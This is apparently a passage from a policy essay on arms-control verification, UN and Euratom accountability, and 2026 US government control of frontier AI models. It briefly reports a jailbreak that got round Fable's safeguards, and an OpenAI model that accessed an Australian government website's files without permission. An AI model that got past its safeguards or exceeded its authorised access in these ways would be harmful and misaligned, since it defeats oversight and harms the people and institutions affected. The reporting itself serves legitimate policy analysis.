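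Satellites were well suited to checking this rule because they could see where the radar was and which way it faced. But the treaty made an exception for radars that tracked objects in space, and the Soviet Union said that this was one of them. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The United States refused to conclude START while the radar remained. In October 1989, after a change of leadership and six years after a single satellite pass had detected the radar, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. The government later dismantled it.

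The second violation concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that the State Department accused Russia of breaking the treaty in every annual report from 2014 to 2018. American officials later said they thought Russia had disguised the tests by firing the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some tests, and over less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

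INF inspections ended in 2001, years before the United States noticed the tests. Even if the inspections had continued, they would probably have missed the missile, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and the monitors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles. The inspectors caught no major cheating, but they may still have been useful, because a government that expects inspectors at its declared bases has a good reason to cheat elsewhere.

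Russia denied the charge, said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States never published most of its evidence. It left the treaty in August 2019, and 16 days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher similar to those in Romania. The American case was much stronger, and NATO governments accepted it, but the treaty had no independent inspectors who could examine both accusations.

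### The end of New START

Both governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching America. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the State Department replied that the Russians had the visas and aircraft they needed. The treaty's joint commission was supposed to settle such disputes, but the Arms Control Association reported that Russia cancelled the commission's November meeting and refused to set another date, citing American policy on the war in Ukraine.

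In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and Russia soon also stopped sending notifications and data. The United States began withholding its own data a few months later. This was the main penalty available, and it left each side knowing less about the other's nuclear forces.

American intelligence could still track Russia's approximate totals. Satellites can count silos, but only an inspector beside an open missile can count the warheads it carries. In January 2025 the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but that it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* (2026) reports that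 the department reached a similar conclusion a year later.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump never formally replied. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His administration wanted to include China, and Thomas DiNanno of the State Department argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. China has refused because its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is far smaller than the American or Russian one.

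No inspection system has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A White House spokeswoman said she knew of no agreement to keep the old limits, and a six-month deal would have expired in August anyway. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

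Both countries could quickly put hundreds more warheads on the missiles they already have. NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists fears each will do so because it suspects the other. New START's ban on interfering with satellites has lapsed too, although satellites are now the main way each side can check on the other.

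### What 99 verification mechanisms show

The American and Soviet practice of checking each other was normal for treaties between two countries. At an online research sprint that Uppsala University hosted in April 2026, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms agreements from 1959 to 2015 (*Who Watches?*, 2026). In agreements between two states, the parties checked each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several states, they did so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, while 26 per cent used a body the treaty created and 21 per cent used an existing outside body.

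International bodies ran 21 per cent of all the mechanisms but carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, which investigate suspected violations. They also tended to have access to wider areas, whereas rival governments' inspectors looked more closely at particular items. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries.

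This conclusion goes further than the data, which count the mechanisms written into agreements, not the violations detected. The chemical weapons treaty has an elaborate challenge procedure that no member has ever used. INF inspectors made nearly 1,400 visits, though they had no comparable right to search undeclared sites. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so the 61 bilateral mechanisms don't represent 61 separate government decisions. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting AI oversight with agreements between governments and laboratories, but their data cover states inspecting other states, which is closer to putting rival governments' inspectors inside AI companies.

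Coe and Vaynman give a better reason to consider an international body. If its inspectors report only whether a country is complying, the country can open its bases without helping its enemy. This works only if both sides trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else secret. They cite American spying through UNSCOM as an example of how a rival can destroy that trust. The INF negotiators got some of the same benefit, without having to trust anyone's neutrality, by limiting what the inspectors' equipment could show.

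### Countries without a seat

The Soviet Union had wanted West Germany, which had its own missiles, to join the INF Treaty. The United States insisted on a treaty between the two superpowers, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl separately promised to scrap the West German missiles. Richter notes that the treaty's inspectors did not verify the destruction of these missiles or of similar ones belonging to Soviet allies.

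The five Western European countries that hosted American missiles had to admit Soviet inspectors. The host countries provided escorts and kept communications open around the clock, and they had 90 minutes to approve an inspection flight. In return, they could accompany the inspectors, object to particular inspectors and ask the Americans for a briefing, but they gained no rights under the treaty itself.

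The European countries that hosted American missiles gained a great deal from the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union destroyed the missiles aimed at them, and the United States withdrew the missiles that had made their bases targets. China also gained, without taking on any duties. The treaty eliminated 162 Soviet SS-20s within range of China and left China free to build similar missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over some of its rights under the treaty, and their officers joined inspections in the United States.

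The collapse of the INF Treaty showed the disadvantage of not being a party to it. Russia's 9M729 missile could reach much of Europe, but European governments had no right to inspect it and relied largely on American intelligence for evidence that it broke the treaty. Germany urged both sides to save the agreement but had no vote on whether the United States should leave.

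## Suing an international body: the UN in Haiti and Euratom in Europe

The European governments that had no vote on the INF Treaty could still take their complaints to Washington. Families and companies have no diplomats to raise their complaints against an international body, so they need a court or a claims office. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the victims could find neither a court nor a claims office to hear them. By contrast, when Euratom, the European nuclear authority, put a German fuel company under outside administrators in 1990, the company could challenge the decision before the European Court of Justice within weeks.

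### How cholera reached Haiti

Haiti had no recorded cholera for at least a century before October 2010. That month a new battalion of UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where cholera is endemic, and moved into a camp near Mirebalais. The UN had not tested the soldiers for the disease. The camp stood beside a stream that flows into the Artibonite, a river where tens of thousands of people got their water. Reporters and investigators saw leaking pipes at the camp and open pits where a contractor emptied its sewage.

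Cholera kills by dehydration, sometimes within hours, but nearly everyone who gets clean water and salts in time survives. Haiti recorded about 820,000 cases and almost 10,000 deaths before the epidemic ended in 2019, and the count probably missed many people who died at home. The disease returned in 2022, in a strain closely related to the one from 2010.

Some scientists at first suspected that bacteria already living in Haiti's coastal waters had multiplied. But Renaud Piarroux, a French epidemiologist who investigated at the Haitian government's request, found that the first patients lived inland, in the village next to the camp, and drew their water from the stream. Cholera then broke out at almost the same time in many communities along the lower Artibonite, as it would if the river had carried it. In 2011 geneticists compared 24 samples of cholera from Nepal with samples from Haiti.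 Three of the Nepalese samples differed from three of the Haitian ones by only one or two letters of DNA out of about four million.

The UN mission at first insisted that the camp's sanitation met international standards. In May 2011, four experts appointed by Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon reported that human waste carrying a South Asian strain of cholera had contaminated the stream, but they blamed a "confluence of circumstances" rather than any particular group. Two years later, when they no longer worked for the UN, the same four wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source. The UN did not publicly acknowledge a role until August 2016.

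### Claims the UN would not consider

Section 2 of the 1946 convention gives the UN its immunity, while section 29 requires it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as contract and injury claims. In its 2004 agreement with Haiti, the UN also promised a standing claims commission. The UN and Haiti would each name one member and agree on a chair. The UN has made similar promises to host governments for decades but has never set one up.

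In November 2011 lawyers for 5,000 victims asked the UN for an apology, clean water and sanitation, and compensation of $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each survivor. Fifteen months later Patricia O'Brien, the UN's chief lawyer, replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would involve a review of political and policy matters. She did not say which matters she meant. Peacekeeping missions routinely compensate people for road accidents and damaged property, and careless disposal of sewage seems closer to those cases than to a policy decision.

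The cost may have been a stronger reason. Paying every recorded victim at the rates the lawyers asked for would have cost about $41 billion, roughly five times the UN's yearly peacekeeping budget. But the UN could have negotiated, and a 1998 General Assembly resolution already limited what it had to pay for an injury or death. In 1965 the UN paid Belgium a lump sum of $1.5 million for harm its troops had done to Belgians in the Congo. Belgium's government had taken up its citizens' claims, but Haiti's government, which relied on the peacekeepers for security, didn't do the same for the victims there.

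### The ruling in Georges v. United Nations

The victims sued in New York in October 2013. The UN did not appear in court, but the US government asked for a dismissal, which a district judge granted in January 2015. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the victims' three arguments against that dismissal.

The victims mainly argued that the UN's immunity depended on its giving victims another way to claim, and that it had lost the protection of section 2 by ignoring section 29. The judges answered that section 2 contains a single exception, for an express waiver, which implies there are no others. The convention also has no words such as "if" or "provided that" to connect the two sections. The victims quoted the UN's own assurance to the International Court of Justice in 1998 that its immunity "does not leave a plaintiff without remedy".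 The judges thought this showed at most that the UN regarded section 29 as an obligation.

The victims also argued that the UN had broken the convention and so could no longer benefit from it. The judges replied that only a state could make this complaint, and no state had. The American citizens among the victims claimed a constitutional right to have a court hear their case. The judges rejected this claim because they thought its reasoning would also abolish the long-established immunities of judges, prosecutors and legislators.

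The judges' reading of the convention is persuasive, but it left the victims with a promise they could not enforce. The judges did not decide whether the UN had broken section 29. The convention allows the International Court of Justice to settle a dispute between the UN and a member state, but no government started one over Haiti.

Another group of victims argued in *LaVenture et al v United Nations* that the UN had already waived its immunity by repeatedly saying it would accept liability for damage its peacekeepers caused without operational necessity. American courts rejected this argument too, because a general promise to accept liability does not waive immunity from lawsuits.

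### The apology and the empty fund

The appeal court ruled on 18 August 2016, just as news broke that the UN had admitted playing a part in the outbreak. UN officials had recently received a confidential report from Philip Alston, one of the UN's own human rights experts, who called their position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". An American lawyer replied in Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) that the court had shown "legally indefensible" to be wrong, though he agreed that the UN ought to offer the victims some kind of process. But Alston's legal criticism was mainly of the UN's refusal to consider the claims, a question the court had left open. He did not ask the UN to give up its immunity in national courts.

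On 1 December 2016 Ban told the General Assembly, "We are profoundly sorry for our role," but the UN still accepted no legal responsibility. It planned to raise $400 million over two years in voluntary contributions from governments, half to fight cholera and half for "material assistance" to victims and their communities. By 2020 it had raised about $21 million, or 5 per cent of the target, which was about $26 for each recorded case. António Guterres, Ban's successor, asked member states to donate about $40 million left over from the Haiti mission's budget, but few agreed.

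The UN later changed its practice and required peacekeepers to be vaccinated against cholera. Its member states could have put the money for Haiti into the compulsory budget, so they are at least as responsible as the Secretariat for the failure to pay.

### Peacekeepers' crimes and the Srebrenica rulings

Under the UN's standard agreements, only the government that sends a soldier on a peacekeeping mission can prosecute him. The UN can investigate, send him home and bar him from later missions. According to an internal UN report that the Associated Press obtained, at least 134 Sri Lankan peacekeepers sexually exploited nine children in Haiti between 2004 and 2007. Sri Lanka recalled 114 of them, and none went to prison. The Associated Press also counted nearly 2,000 allegations of sexual abuse and exploitation against peacekeepers and other UN staff worldwide over twelve years.

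Since 2016 the Security Council has supported sending whole units home, and in 2021 the UN removed about 450 Gabonese soldiers from the Central African Republic over such allegations. But the UN has no troops of its own, so a mission commander who expels a battalion must find a government willing to replace it.

The families of men murdered at Srebrenica had more success because they could sue the Netherlands, which had sent the peacekeepers. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town, which Dutch soldiers were protecting for the UN, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the UN itself was immune. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that ruling in 2013, even though the families had no other way to claim against the UN.

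In 2013, however, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for the deaths of three men whom its soldiers had made leave their compound. The soldiers were under UN command, but the Dutch government had effective control of their actions at the time. In 2019 the court also found the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 other men from the compound. It set the state's share at 10 per cent, its estimate of the men's chance of escaping the Bosnian Serbs if the Dutch had let them stay. The government later offered €15,000 to each widow and €10,000 to other close relatives.

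The payments were small and came after more than twenty years, but Dutch judges had ruled against their own government in favour of foreigners. Suing the country that sent the peacekeepers depends on that country having independent courts and enough money to pay. Haitians had little prospect of compensation from Nepal.

### Euratom's powers over companies

Euratom covers the European Union's civil nuclear industry, and the European Commission acts as its executive. The Commission's inspectors can enter nuclear sites, read the records and question the staff. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, finds that the Commission has equal powers only in EU competition law. If a government is at fault, the Commission can order it to end the violation by a deadline and then take it to court, according to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing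 the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016).

The Commission can also punish companies directly. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court 7 December 1990* (1990) lists the four possible sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning
2. the loss of benefits such as financial or technical help
3. up to four months under outside administrators, whom the Commission and the national government choose together
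4. the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The company can appeal to the court, and an appeal suspends the sanction unless the judges order otherwise. Anyone harmed by Euratom's institutions or staff in the performance of their duties can claim damages in the same court. The treaty excludes material for military use, so the system does not cover France's nuclear weapons and did not cover Britain's before it left Euratom in 2020.

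### The missing pallet at Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels made reactor fuel at Lingen, in north-western Germany, with uranium from its American parent company. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how the company shipped some to America by mistake. On 8 May 1990 workers left a pallet with three boxes of low-enriched uranium, about 147 kilograms in all, outdoors near containers awaiting return to America. Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry with a shipment of empty containers. He noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels saying that the containers were empty. The uranium flew from Luxembourg to Seattle, and a routine radiation check at the parent company's plant revealed it on 15 May, with the seals intact. The Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

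The shipment contained roughly 5 kilograms of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb, since the IAEA's significant quantity for uranium at such low enrichment is 75 kilograms. The Commission accepted that nobody had tried to divert the uranium and that the company's annual stocktake had been almost exactly right. But the company had failed for a week to notice that enriched uranium was missing, and it had broken the rules on record-keeping and advance notice of exports.

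The Commission considered a warning too mild and put the company under outside administration for four months. The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give orders to managers and staff, but only on nuclear safeguards. They started on 21 August, and the company sued on 6 October. In December, with two weeks of the administration left, the European Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement, partly because the company did not object to the administrators staying.

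The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) ended the case. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency summarised the arguments. The company said that a simple mistake could not be a serious violation. The judges replied that the rules on diversion were fundamental to Euratom's work, and that the mistake had kept the Commission from knowing at all times how much uranium the company held. The company also pointed out that the breach was over, and that it had changed its procedures before the administrators arrived. The judges found nothing in the treaty that limited sanctions to continuing breaches. Finally, the company argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. The judges answered that inspectors could only check the accounts, whereas administrators could impose changes against the management's will.

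The company lost on every point. The ruling came more than two years after the administrators had left, so even a victory would not have spared it the four months of outside control. But the Commission had to publish its evidence, give its reasons and defend them before independent judges, and the UN never had to do any of this over the cholera claims.

The Commission was more lenient with the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992), inspectors complained in March 1991 about unrecorded movements of uranium at the authority's Dounreay site in Scotland. The movements continued, and a stocktake at one of the site's plants in November left an unacceptable amount unaccounted for, although later checks reduced the gap considerably. The Commission issued only a warning because the authority had already closed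 the plant, and the faults could not recur while it stayed shut. That reason is sensible, but the Lingen company also had something in its favour, since it had reported its mistake and begun to correct it. Two cases are too few to show whether the Commission favours government-owned operators.

### What Euratom's record leaves out

Kilb, who works for Euratom, says nobody has detected a major diversion since 1958 and credits Euratom's legal powers for this. That is hard to reconcile with the disappearance of about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate in 1968. A German company bought the concentrate in Belgium and shipped it from Antwerp, supposedly to Italy. It never arrived and almost certainly went to Israel's nuclear programme. Euratom learned of the loss within months, but the public did not hear about it until 1977.

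The court has also been more useful to nuclear companies than to people who live near their plants. Lexploria summarises a 1993 case in which a Portuguese uranium producer won a ruling that the Commission had acted unlawfully by failing to decide on its complaint, though the company later failed to get damages. The province of Upper Austria, which owned farmland about 60 kilometres from the Czech nuclear power station at Temelín, asked an Austrian court to restrain the plant. In 2009 the European judges ruled that Austria could not allow such a lawsuit against a licensed Czech plant while its law protected licensed Austrian ones. *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* treats the Temelín case as a milestone because few others have raised substantial questions of Euratom law.

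### Why international bodies want immunity

The UN's 1998 assurance, which the Haitian victims quoted, came from a case that shows why immunity is useful. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was investigating threats to judicial independence for the UN. After he criticised Malaysian courts in a magazine interview, companies sued him in those courts for more than $100 million. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune. Without that protection, a government could bankrupt or imprison an investigator through judges it controlled. Inspectors face similar risks. In 2019 Iran temporarily stopped an IAEA inspector from leaving the country after accusing her of setting off an explosives detector.

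Euratom does not need absolute immunity because its members share a court with judges from every member state, and no single government can use that court against an inspector. The UN's members have no equivalent court for claims by individuals. If the national courts of all 193 member states could hear such claims, the UN would be exposed to the least independent judges among them.

But the International Court of Justice also noted in 1999 that immunity from lawsuits is a separate question from compensation, and that the UN has to settle claims under section 29. Employees can already seek compensation without going to a national court. The tribunal awarded damages to José Bustani and Brendan Whelan against an organisation that was immune in national courts. Outsiders need something similar, and the UN's experience in Kosovo suggests that a purely advisory panel is not enough. The UN governed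 the territory after the 1999 war and housed Roma families in lead-contaminated camps. In 2016 the UN's own human rights panel recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret and set up another voluntary fund, to which governments gave almost nothing.

A working claims process would therefore need independent members who can make binding awards, and compulsory contributions to fund those awards. It would also need to cap them, since unlimited liability for a disaster like Haiti's could bankrupt a peacekeeping mission or make governments unwilling to start one.

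An inspectorate could afford such a process more easily than a peacekeeping force could, because it is more likely to leak a trade secret or damage equipment than to start an epidemic. Yet under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality. A chemical company that lost a secret formula this way could ask for the inspector's dismissal, but it could not claim damages from the organisation. An AI company would have good reason to refuse to show inspectors its model weights on the same terms.

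### Suing a powerful state from abroad

A foreigner with a claim against a powerful government often has little more chance of success than the Haitians did. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state's immunity in foreign courts covered even German war crimes in Italy, so the claimant usually has to sue in the state's own courts, under its rules. American law has allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence since 1946, but not for injuries suffered abroad.

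The closest American parallel to Haiti happened in Guatemala. Between 1946 and 1948, US government researchers deliberately exposed about 1,300 Guatemalan prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to sexually transmitted diseases. President Barack Obama apologised in 2010, after a historian found the records. Victims and their families sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2012 because the injuries had happened abroad. The government promised about $1.8 million for research ethics and disease prevention, but nothing for the victims.

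Secrecy can also obstruct a lawsuit. In 2003 Macedonian police mistook Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, for a terrorist suspect and handed him to the CIA, which held him for months in Afghanistan. American judges dismissed his lawsuit because it would have exposed state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights had no authority over the United States, but it ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000.

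Under a 1942 law, US military officers can pay foreigners for harm that American forces cause outside combat, normally up to $100,000, but claimants cannot appeal to a court if the officers refuse. Congress can also create a special compensation scheme, as it did for the Marshall Islands, and leave it underfunded.

Some other democracies have been easier to sue. After a High Court judge allowed test cases to go ahead, Britain agreed in 2013 to pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, to settle the claims of more than 5,000 Kenyans whom colonial officials had abused in the 1950s. In Russia or China, foreigners have no realistic prospect of a ruling like the High Court's against the military or security services.

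## How the United States and China control advanced AI today

Foreigners who cannot sue a powerful state for past harm have even less say in how it controls a new technology. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and no international inspectorate monitors how either government supervises them. In 2026 the American government cut off worldwide access to two models in one evening, and it also used AI to help choose targets in a war. The Chinese government has broader legal powers over AI companies but reveals much less about how it uses those powers.

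### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Filters kept Fable from answering certain questions about hacking and biology.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

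A researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the administration about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that amounted to asking Fable to read a program and repair its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Officials reportedly had no plans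 to restrict those other models, which weakens the government's explanation, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product.

The Commerce Department acted within three days of Fable's release, while the IAEA spent five months checking the tip about the Tehran warehouse. But the department's letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger, and the company had no formal hearing. American and British government experts had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and no tester had found a method that defeated them broadly.

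Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted Congress to create that power by law, with a fair and transparent procedure.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology. It also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country, including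 America's allies.

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this covers someone who merely uses Fable, because the user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival might ask millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is known as distillation. But giving a foreigner in America a finished program is not an export under the department's rules, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

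Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already applied.

The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access, still sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). A customer in London would have had a weaker case, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution.

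### A list of approved customers

The government's initial ban on Mythos was based on nationality. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use the model, including their foreign employees. A French engineer at an American company on the list could therefore use Mythos, but a French company could not.

Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable, which became available worldwide again. Mythos returned only to American organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. The company promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign research teams to officials' concerns, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s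 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The wider arrangement between the White House and AI companies is voluntary. An executive order from early June invites developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government had already signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

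By July both companies needed explicit government approval for the lists of customers who could use their most sensitive models, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that companies took part voluntarily. That account is hard to take at face value, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just seen the government shut down its main new product. An informal request also gives a company or its customers very little to challenge in court.

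The US government has technical expertise in its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. But Gizmodo reported that the executive order gave similar work to a new group and left it unclear whether the center would be free to publish its findings. If it cannot publish them, Congress and foreign governments will have to trust the White House's account of the tests.

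### What allies could do

Britain's experts had helped to test Fable, but Britain lost access to it along with everyone else. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the British government spent days lobbying for an exemption, and that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes access to the best models as a new instrument of American influence. Britain faced a practical danger because defenders of computer networks increasingly rely on AI. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that an American decision could now weaken the protection of British power, water and other essential services.

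In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The institute, which Britain set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body that tests AI models. The administration said it wanted to be sure that models were secure before American companies shared them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

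The request became public the week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the UN promoting the institute as a leader in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". That same week, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission. Australia had no right to inspect the American model, even though the model had harmed it.

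The administration dropped its request in October, after British lobbying and a summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III. By December the institute had published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's next Mythos model, so the change had taken effect. But Britain received this access as a favour and had no right to it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

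### The request to pause cryptography research

The latest American intervention concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects private communications. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. While testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the methods that secure the internet.

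In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the government first, restricted access to the findings and added safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They did not name any algorithms or announce a pause. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat.

Secrecy is reasonable while engineers replace the vulnerable methods, because publishing the weaknesses would help criminals. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may soon make the same discoveries. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because its job includes both breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. Most foreigners who use the affected methods cannot find out whether the agency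 will exploit the weaknesses before they are fixed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that AI made surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers had not foreseen, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

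On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to his terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that he threatened either to declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two designations are hard to reconcile.

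More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even for civilian purposes.

Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures. This justification relied on the idea that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude inside military systems, but by the August ruling nobody disputed that the company had no such access. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

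A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own ban by two votes to one, under a different law. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the California case concerned a narrower law, which requires that an adversary be involved. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely.

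An army can reasonably refuse software that might not carry out its orders. Ordering other companies to boycott the supplier, Anthropic, was an abuse. A national court stopped it within four weeks, whereas José Bustani, the dismissed head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, waited fifteen months for a ruling on his dismissal. But Anthropic was a rich American company with constitutional rights. The restrictions it defended also did little for foreigners. Its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms expressly allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence.

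### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children.

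Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

All these accounts could be true. A program can process an old record correctly and still put a school on a list of targets, and an officer can approve the list without noticing the mistake. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have shared the work and may have prepared targets in advance, but the pace must have made it harder to check each one. If AI contributed to the deaths at Minab, it may have done so mainly by making that pace possible.

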